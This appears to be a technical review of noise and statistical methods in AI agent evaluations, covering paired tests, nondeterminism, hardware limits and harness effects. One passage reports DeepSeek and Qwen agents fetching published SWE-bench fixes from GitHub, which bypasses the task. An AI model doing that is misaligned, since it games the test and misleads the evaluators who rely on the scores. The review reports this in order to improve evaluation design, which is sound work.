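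The correlation for Opus's counts also rose, from −0.25 in the first round to 0.79 for the averages. The first-round figure was low partly because of how the runs happened to be paired. Only the seed links runs with the hint to runs without it, so for each seed, any of the three runs with the hint can be paired with any of the three without it. Wang recommends estimating the noise from all such pairs, which here give a correlation of about 0.23 between single runs. The 0.79 probably overstates the effect of the seeds, since Opus's counts without the hint gave no sign that some seeds were harder than others.

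The formula also shows that extra runs on old seeds reduce only the last term, while new seeds reduce every term. For a fixed number of runs, the best design for estimating a difference is therefore one run per system on as many seeds as possible, provided a new seed takes no more resources than another run on an old one. Repeats make sense when the set of questions is small and fixed, as in most published benchmarks. A few repeats are useful in any case, because without them you can't separate random variation between runs from differences between seeds.

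Repeated runs are especially useful for checking a standard error that looks too small. Subtracting Opus's average gain from Sol's on each seed gives an estimate of the interaction in Memphis. The five differences are 6.7, 4.0, 4.7, 6.7 and 7.0 lamps, with a mean of 5.8 and a standard error of 0.61. But Opus's repeated runs varied so much that this variation alone should contribute a standard error of about 1.27. The 0.61 is smaller because the two agents' gains happened to line up across these five seeds. A more cautious calculation treats the gains as independent and uses 1.27 for Opus's part, which gives a standard error of 1.66. The interaction is still 3.5 times this standard error.

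### Giving two models the same random draws

Even when two models answer the same questions, separate random draws can make their scores differ. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) made both models share the same randomness. One standard way to draw a token is to take the logarithm of each token's probability, add a random number generated for that token, and choose the token with the highest total. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at each position. Two identical copies of a model would then write identical answers, and the evaluator would see at once that they are equally good. With separate draws, the copies would get different questions wrong, and it could take many answers to establish that neither is better.

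Coupling doesn't change how often a model gives any particular answer, so the expected difference in accuracy stays the same, but the shared randomness adds to the covariance. On computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, coupled runs of two small Llama models of different sizes needed 40% fewer samples to reach a given precision. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of itself, and disappeared for very different ones.

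The method requires the two models to share a token vocabulary and the evaluator to have access to their next-token probabilities, so it best suits a developer comparing versions of its own model. It is also unlikely to help much on long agent tasks, because sharing random numbers has little effect once the two agents are reading different replies.

Coupling can change the result when the score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Suppose there are two possible answers, one better than the other. Model A gives the better one with probability 0.5, and model B with probability 0.4. With separate draws, A wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and B wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. With shared draws, B gives the better answer only when A does, so A wins 10% of the time, B never wins, and the rest are ties.

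A's lead is ten points in both cases, but with three or more models the order can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| | Better answer, prompt 1 | Better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

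Model 1 ranks last with separate random draws and first with shared ones. It gives the better answer most often on average, 70% of the time against 69% and 69.5% for the other two, so the shared draws give the more sensible order here. The two methods disagree because of how a win rate treats ties. If each tie counted as half a win, both would rank the three models by their average rate of better answers.

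With real models and GPT-4o as the judge, the effect was smaller. Coupling produced more ties between similar models, but it also gave different ranks to a Llama model and its 8-bit compressed copy, which had shared first place under separate draws.

### Choosing a test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. A two-sided test counts extreme results in either direction, and a one-sided test counts only those in the direction predicted beforehand. The choice of statistical test depends mainly on the form of the scores and the number of pairs.

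For pass-or-fail tasks, McNemar's test is the usual choice. It uses only the tasks that one system passed and the other failed. If the systems are equally good, each such task is as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose system A solves 375 of 500 tasks and system B solves 360, a lead of three percentage points. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.28. If A alone solved 40 tasks and B alone solved 25, McNemar's test gives 0.06. If the split was 20 to 5, it gives 0.003. Both splits produce the same totals, so a reader of a leaderboard can't tell which one occurred.

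A t-test on the paired differences is the standard method for graded scores, provided the differences are not too irregular. Jarmak ran two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 in the first comparison. After each configuration had run three times on every task, with scores averaged per task, the lead was 0.0035 and the t statistic was 2.41. With five pairs, the t statistic has to exceed 2.78, so the test found no reliable difference. Counting all 15 runs as separate pairs would have lowered that threshold without adding any tasks.

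The sign test makes fewer assumptions because it uses only the direction of each difference. Sol did better with the hint on all five seeds. If the hint made no difference and there were no ties, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. This is the smallest one-sided p-value that five seeds can produce. The smallest two-sided value is about 0.06, so a two-sided test needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level, however large the effect. Because only direction counts, a gain of one lamp on each seed would have given the same p-value as Sol's gains of six to twelve.

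The bootstrap, a resampling method, suits scores that aren't simple averages. The analyst draws a new sample of questions or seeds at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. The analyst does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must include every result from both systems on that question or seed, or the pairing is lost.

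With few seeds, resampling them gives too narrow a range. The intervals for the hint's benefit in Memphis, 6.6 to 10.2 lamps for Sol and 0.3 to 4.4 for Opus, match those from resampling. The t distribution gives wider intervals, 5.2 to 11.2 for Sol and −0.9 to 5.7 for Opus. Sol's gain is clear with either method, but the t interval for Opus includes zero. Jarmak cites reinforcement-learning experiments in which bootstrap comparisons of identical methods, with fewer than ten runs, showed a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

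The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable on small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions in which the model's true success rate was known. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which extend two standard errors either way and rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals and the usual intervals for paired comparisons also fell short of 95%.

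The usual formula fails most clearly at extreme scores. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, gives nearly the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval for a single model and the Bayesian one for paired comparisons. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true success rates from the same distribution the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the usual formula.

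Miller recommends the usual formula, but is writing mostly about benchmarks with many questions, where the formula and its alternatives give similar results. For benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, the alternatives seem the safer default and are just as easy to compute.

### Finding the smallest detectable difference

An evaluator can work out before a test how large a difference it is likely to detect. The usual aim is an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level. For that, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. If the true difference were only 1.96 standard errors, the test would miss it half the time. With the variance of a paired difference from the formula for repeated runs, the smallest detectable difference is

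δ = 2.8 × √{[ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K] / n}

where ω² stands for Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B). Solving for n gives the number of questions or seeds needed to detect a chosen δ.

Miller applies this to a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. With the corrected value of 1/12 for ω² and a sampling variance of 1/6 for each model, the smallest difference the test can detect is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten (Miller's printed figures are 13.2 and 7.5). Without sampling noise, detecting a three-point difference would take about 730 questions, compared with the 969 in the paper. Most leads between neighbouring models are too small for a 198-question test to detect reliably.

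The variances in a power calculation have to come from earlier results or a pilot, and the target should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. Jarmak warns against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, which only restates the p-value. When a test with too little power does find a significant difference, it also tends to overstate its size. If the true difference is two points and only estimates above six reach significance, every significant estimate is more than three times the true difference.

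With five seeds, the multiplier is about 3.7 instead of 2.8. Based on the spread of its gains, one round of Sol's runs could reliably detect an effect of about four lamps, and the hint's effect was twice that. One round of Opus's runs could reliably detect only an effect of more than nine lamps, so its first-round result of 0.0 was nearly uninformative.

Opus's repeated runs had a variance of 9.7 without the hint and 14.6 with it. With one run per seed at each hint level, a new study would need at least 22 seeds to detect a gain of three lamps for Opus, and at least 48 to detect a gain of two. It would need more if the hint's effect varied from seed to seed.

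## How much scores move when an evaluation is simply rerun

The formulas for comparing two systems need a value for run-to-run variance, and the direct way to measure it is to repeat an evaluation without changing anything. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one harness, with scores from 21.4% to 26.4%.

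The standard deviation of the ten scores was mostly between one and two points. At 1.5 points, if two equally good systems each complete one round (one run of every task), their scores typically differ by about two points. Detecting a true gain of two points would take about nine rounds of each system, and detecting a gain of one point would take about 35. These figures don't include the noise from the choice of tasks.

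### Steady totals and unsteady tasks

Scores on individual tasks vary much more between runs than total scores do. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one setup of GLM-5.1 five times, and the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed a formal check in some runs and failed it in others, while 15 passed in all five and one failed in all five. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

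The two kinds of variation are connected. Suppose that two rounds disagree on a share I of n pass-or-fail tasks. A task with success probability p gives different results in two rounds with probability 2p(1 − p), and it adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks solved. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the total score is therefore

√(I / 2n)

as Bounite and Iklassov (2026) show in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. By this formula, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified means that about 22% of the tasks change result from one round to the next. On the 30 problems of a year's AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers use as a benchmark, the same share would produce a standard deviation of six points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) shows the same dependence on size. Two evaluations of one trained model differed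 by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks.

A rerun is more likely to change a ranking when the scores are close. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up existing programs, ran eight systems three times each. The same systems came first, second and last in every round. The leader averaged 35.8% and the runner-up 29.7%, a gap too large for noise of a few points to reverse. The third and fourth systems were only 0.6 points apart on average, and they swapped places.

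In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found much less stability on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran three harnesses with two models, 52 times for each pairing, and scored each finished program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores within a pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Retraining and rescoring a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in what the agents had built. The runs' seed numbers were only labels that no code read. An average over hundreds of tasks would be steadier, but a company that wants an agent for one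 job faces the larger variation of a single task.

### Variation at temperature zero

Scores vary between runs even when sampling is switched off by setting the temperature to zero. For Qwen3-32B in a minimal harness, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.7 points at a temperature of 0.6 and 1.2 points at zero. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who uses temperature zero to get repeatable scores may therefore be testing a considerably weaker system.

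The remaining variation comes partly from rounding on the model server. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In an example from *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the server adds numbers. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, this is the main reason identical requests get different answers. In one test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs, which were the same for the first 102 tokens.

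These rounding differences matter only when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several kinds of processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. They also affect runs above temperature zero, even with a fixed sampling seed, because the seed fixes the random draws but not the token probabilities. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with more digits, using 32-bit numbers, largely solves the problem. Software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch does too, but customers of commercial services usually can't choose either option.

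One changed token has little effect on a short answer. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 requests that each required one or more correctly written tool calls, and repeated the test ten times at temperature zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the requests had results that differed between runs. Small differences can grow over a long agent task, because a different word can lead to a different command, which returns different text for the model to read. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

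Bounite and Iklassov removed server noise by running open models on their own machines, one request at a time. Rerunning a 400-case benchmark on the same server then gave the same result on every case. When the server batched requests, a rerun changed 1.4 to 6.3% of the results for four models. Through commercial services, a rerun changed 13.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Even without batching, results were repeatable only within one running copy of the server. On another benchmark, two copies with identical settings gave different results on 116 of 397 cases. One had compiled its code afresh and the other had loaded a stored version. Bounite and Iklassov suspect the copies rounded differently, but they didn't isolate the cause.

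A simulated user adds another source of variation. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer whose requests the agent handles, so a change in either model's wording can redirect the conversation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 τ-bench shop tasks, at temperature zero and with an identical configuration. It scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second.

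That is a rise of 13 points, but it comes from only two tasks, which failed at first and then passed. When two tasks change, they have an even chance of changing in the same direction. With that share of changed results, two rounds of 15 tasks typically differ by about nine points, and two rounds of 500 tasks by 1.6. The retest doesn't show whether the agent or the customer diverged first. Separating them would require replaying the same customer messages, which stops making sense once the agent asks a different question. Memphis has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Opus's lamp count on one seed there ranged from zero to eight without the hint.

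### Hardware and time limits

The scores of agents that write and run programs also depend on the machine the agents work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that come with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard's. Its system killed a task's container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

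Anthropic then tested one Claude model in one harness with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between strict enforcement and the threefold setting, the success rate changed no more than expected by chance, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no limit, the success rate rose by almost four points, while errors fell by only 1.6. Overall, the success rate was six points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

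Extra memory up to the threefold setting therefore mainly fixed a fault in the test, while memory beyond that made some tasks easier. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing many data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and never reach the limit. A memory setting can thus unintentionally favour one AI model over another.

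The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems run ten times each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other developers' models. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but didn't measure this.

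Slow responses matter most when the time limit is in minutes. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. The share was 18% for a set of multiple-choice questions on astronomy and 72% for predicting how RNA molecules fold. The study doesn't separate delays caused by slow machines from delays caused by the agent's choices. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dealt with the problem by recalibrating its resources with Anthropic's method and allowing eight hours for every task, a limit that the strongest models rarely or never reach.

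### A seed that changes the order of the tools

Reruns measure only the effects of what varies between them, so they can miss the effect of a choice that stays fixed. The clearest example is in Agent Security Bench, the 400-case benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied. Each case offers the agent a few tools and records whether an attack succeeded, and the total score is the share of attacks that did. The harness collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. Python lists the names in an order that depends on a number called the hash seed, and it draws a new seed each time the program starts unless someone fixes it. The hash seed is neither an environment seed nor a sampling seed, and it has nothing to do with the agent or the attack being tested.

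With the same hash seed on the same server, all seven open models gave identical results when the authors repeated the test. With different hash seeds, they did not:

| Model | Seeds tried | Results that differ between two seeds, on average | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 14.2% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 9.5% | 1.8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 6.0% | 2.5 points |
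| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 4 | 5.1% | 2.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 4.0% | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2.3% | 1.5 points |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two seeds that differed most gave different results on 68 of 400 cases (17%). The overall success rate moved much less because changes from success to failure partly offset changes from failure to success. If the 68 changes went in random directions, the number of successes would typically change by about eight, or two percentage points. Gemma-3-27B had the same success rate, 8.2%, at two seeds that disagreed on 7% of the cases.

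The tool order explains all of these differences. The authors made 20,770 comparisons of results for the same case under two seeds. In 5,439 of them, both seeds produced the same tool order, and the result never changed. All 1,313 changes occurred in comparisons where the order differed. On a second security benchmark, whose harness lists tools in a fixed order, a new hash seed changed none of 397 results.

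Fixing the hash seed makes a run repeatable because the tools then appear in the same order every time, but the evaluator tests each case with only one of the possible orders. Ten rounds with that seed would give the same results whether or not the order mattered, so the evaluator might conclude that the score had no noise. A colleague using another seed could get a different result on one case in six.

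Sorting the tools alphabetically has the same drawback and can also bias the total. In this benchmark, the names of one kind of tool all begin with a capital letter, and those of the other kind with a lowercase letter. Python's default sort puts capitals first, so the capitalized kind always heads the list. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.2% with sorted tools and 29.5% with the order reversed. Of the 93 results that changed, 84 changed in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. The order also affected the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which was 0.4 points with one order and 12.6 points with the other.

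The paper's remedy is to shuffle the tools separately for each case. The evaluator draws a random key, and the harness uses it, together with the case's identifier and each tool's content, to compute a pseudorandom number for each tool. It then lists the tools in the order of these numbers, so the order in which Python supplied them no longer matters. With a fixed key, changing the hash seed altered no results for any of the seven models, whereas in the original harness it had altered between 7 and 59 of the 400 results.

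The order of the tools still influences the agent, and two keys give different results about as often as two hash seeds do. But the evaluator can draw several keys and average the scores. Over twelve keys, Llama-3.1-8B's total averaged 38.1%, between the figures for the two sorted orders. Each case has its own shuffle, so the cases vary independently, as the formula for the standard deviation requires. The formula gives 1.3 points for one key and about 0.5 for the average of eight. A hash seed reorders the tools in all the cases at once, and the variance of the total across hash seeds was 1.7 times what the formula predicts.

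One of the benchmark's defences lowered the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points at one hash seed and by 1.8 at another. The undefended rate alone varied by up to five points between seeds, so these results left open whether the defence had any effect. The authors then ran the model under eight new keys, with and without the defence. The defence lowered the rate under every key, by an average of 4.8 points.

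Shuffling helps only with a dependence that someone has thought to look for. Scores can also depend on a prompt's wording, which a harness author usually chooses once. Chen and colleagues reworded prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a general instruction to use the tools when needed. They report that this caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as a rerun. However, that ratio compares the spread of differences on single requests with the spread of whole scores, which is naturally much smaller. On the same scale, their tables show that two wordings gave different results on about 2.5% of requests for a small Llama model, while two reruns did so on about 0.1%. The figures were about 3.5% and 1.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about 1.0% in both cases for a larger Llama model. Rewording therefore changed more results than a rerun for the first two models, but not for the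 larger Llama.

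## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

To measure how much a harness contributes to a score, an experimenter changes the harness and keeps everything else the same. For Wang and colleagues, that means using the same tasks, environments, model version, serving software, time limit, run seeds and context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once).

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of work. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions in each harness, with three runs per question.

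The simplest harness, ReAct, is a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model plans the next steps, carries them out, and then accepts the answer or sends it back for more work. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes one full plan without using tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table gives the percentage of Level 2 runs with a correct answer, counting a run as wrong if a technical error ended it. Each gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses.

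| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap | Gap without runs lost to one software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 | 22 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 | 60 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 | 66 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

The study's headline figure is Opus's 28-point gain over its ReAct score. With the planner-actor-rater harness, 180 of Opus's 258 runs gave correct answers, 32 gave wrong ones, and 46 never finished. In 43 of those 46, Anthropic's web-fetching service returned an error code that was missing from the company's own software library. If the unfinished runs count as wrong, Opus scores 70%, which is 14 points above its ReAct score. If those 43 runs are excluded, it scores 84%, which is 28 points above. The fault tended to occur after the harness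 had shortened a long record, so it probably affected harder questions more often, and the true gain is likely between 14 and 28 points.

None of the ReAct runs had this fault, because the ReAct harness used a different web tool. It gave the model a browser to navigate and no text editor, while the other two harnesses had a web search and an editor. The study's main weakness is that any gap involving ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Opus scored 84% and 82% in the two harnesses with identical tools once the faulty runs were excluded, so most of its 28-point gap could come from the web search.

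Some models still scored very differently across harnesses when the tools were the same. Haiku lost 20 points when it had to write its whole plan in advance, while Gemini gained 11.

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The Level 1 results for Anthropic's models fit this prediction. Without the faulty runs, the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed at Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. The small Level 1 gap for Opus may also be weak evidence that it depends less on the harness, because it already scored 83% with ReAct and had less room to improve.

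The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. If three harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the gap would average 3.4 points. GPT-5.5's gaps of four points at Level 1 and six at Level 2 are therefore weak evidence that the harness affected its scores at all.

### Similar scores at different costs

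Other experiments found much smaller gaps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source coding harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests command-line work. Each system attempted each task once.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
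| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Scores for the same model differed by at most eight points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The agents took similar numbers of turns, so the difference comes from the number of tokens per turn.

Part of the 40-fold difference probably comes from how tokens were counted. Goose's totals average about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, but a harness normally resends its instructions and the record so far at every turn, and even a minimal harness starts with more than 750 tokens. Vats and Golev took Goose's figures from a single total that Goose reports, and they acknowledge that harnesses may count tokens differently.

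Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculated costs from the model vendors' list prices and found a narrower range. The most expensive of three harnesses cost 3% more than the cheapest with one DeepSeek model, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. But mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104. *A²E* (2026) compared nine harnesses around GPT-5.6 Sol. Their token use on a web research benchmark varied almost tenfold, but their success rates were similar.

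Liu and Han also reran unchanged systems as a control, which most harness experiments lack. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs with the same model and harness typically gave different results on 13% of the tasks. Runs also differed on 13% when only the harness changed, and on 26% when only the model changed. A comparison between harnesses includes all the noise of a rerun, so these figures suggest that the harness itself had little effect.

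Four of the models also attempted a set of 445 mostly easier tasks. On that set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. OpenCode made a larger difference, lowering one model's score and raising another's. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in both rounds with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. But on the larger set, DeepSeek's scores with OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were within two points of each other, so a harness's effect on a model may not hold for the same model on other tasks.

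A single round could have misled Liu and Han. In the first round with the DeepSeek model on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. With both rounds combined, no difference between harnesses was statistically significant.

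METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two products with the plainer harnesses that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses by default. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's harness in 14.5% of samples. The comparison slightly favours METR's harnesses, because preliminary results suggested that each model had been paired with the better of METR's two defaults.

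### Why some gaps are large and others small

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. The largest gap in Vats and Golev's results is eight points, between Goose and the higher-scoring OpenCode when both ran MiniMax. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so their experiment is compatible with gaps as large as many of Starace's. Liu and Han calculate that a paired test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

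Small samples also make the largest gap in a study look impressive. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with each of τ-bench's four built-in harness strategies, which differ, for example, in whether the model writes out its reasoning before each action. One model's score changed by up to 0.267 between strategies. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one strategy and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks per strategy, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, which is about as large as the noise in a single trial. None of the differences was statistically significant.

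The measured effect of changing the harness also depends on which harnesses are compared. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let the model run commands and decide what to do next, so a capable model can work in much the same way in each. When Liu and Han checked which source files the agents had edited, the files overlapped as much between two runs in different harnesses as between two runs in the same one. Starace, by contrast, changed both the tools and the way the work was divided. In the grid of models and harnesses that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested, changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The relative size of these effects depends heavily on how different the chosen models are, so the result can't show that harnesses matter more than models in general.

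A model can score higher or lower in its own developer's harness than in a general one. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's harness than in Inspect, a general evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its developer's harness than in Inspect. On one group of cases, the GLM model's overall failure rate was nearly the same in both harnesses, but it failed in different ways. It acted too early in 66% of runs in its developer's harness and 29% in Inspect, and failed to act at all in 1% and 37%, respectively.

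How much a harness changes a model's score may depend most on the tasks. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The starting harness had only a command line and a way to submit an answer. Replacing it with harnesses built by human engineers raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 35 points on search tasks, from 11.7 to 46.7, and by 5.5 points on office tasks.

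To choose tasks for the benchmark, Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidates in 12 harnesses. For each task, they correlated the harnesses' scores on it with their average scores on all the other tasks. A positive correlation means that harnesses that do better on the other tasks also tend to do better on this one. The correlation was zero or negative for 397 tasks, or 17%. The share was 44% for GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, but only 6% for BrowseComp, a test of web search. The average score on the GDPval tasks was 0.80 across the 12 harnesses, so many of them were probably too easy to show a difference between harnesses.

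A correlation based on twelve harnesses is only rough. A task that didn't respond to the harness would still show a positive correlation about half the time, so the true share of unresponsive tasks could be as high as a third. Huang and colleagues dropped the 397 tasks and favoured the most responsive of the rest, so the gains on Evo-Bench overstate how much a better harness would help on an ordinary mix of tasks.

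Evo-Bench also bears on Starace's failed prediction. GLM-5.2 rewrote the harness separately for three models, which had scored 13.9, 29.7 and 38.0 in the starting harness. They gained 15.3, 13.8 and 10.4 points respectively, so the strongest model gained least. But each result comes from a single attempt at rewriting, and the three models ended up with different harnesses. It is still unclear whether models become less sensitive to the harness as they improve, and the answer may differ between kinds of task.

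### Tools and planning

Removing a tool has little effect when another can do the same job. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools and, in a separate test, its command line. In both cases Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks. Lacking a tool matters more when the remaining ones can't do its job well. The large gain on Evo-Bench's search tasks came from harnesses with proper tools for finding and reading web pages, for which a bare command line is a poor substitute.

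An extra tool can also let the agent bypass the task. Liu and Han gave agents web access in their early runs, and the bugs in SWE-bench Verified have published fixes. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 runs. The runs that fetched it passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for runs that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs, so web access would have distorted the comparison between models as well as raising the scores. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked the network.

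A separate planning step can keep an agent from wandering, but it also commits the agent to decisions made before seeing any evidence. The planner in Starace's planner-then-executor harness can't open a file or search the web, and the executor gets no revised plan if the first one is wrong. Haiku, the weakest of the five models, did worst with this harness. Starace had expected the harness to help on the 16 questions with attached files, where the order of operations matters, but found no reliable benefit. METR saw a similar problem in Claude Code. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

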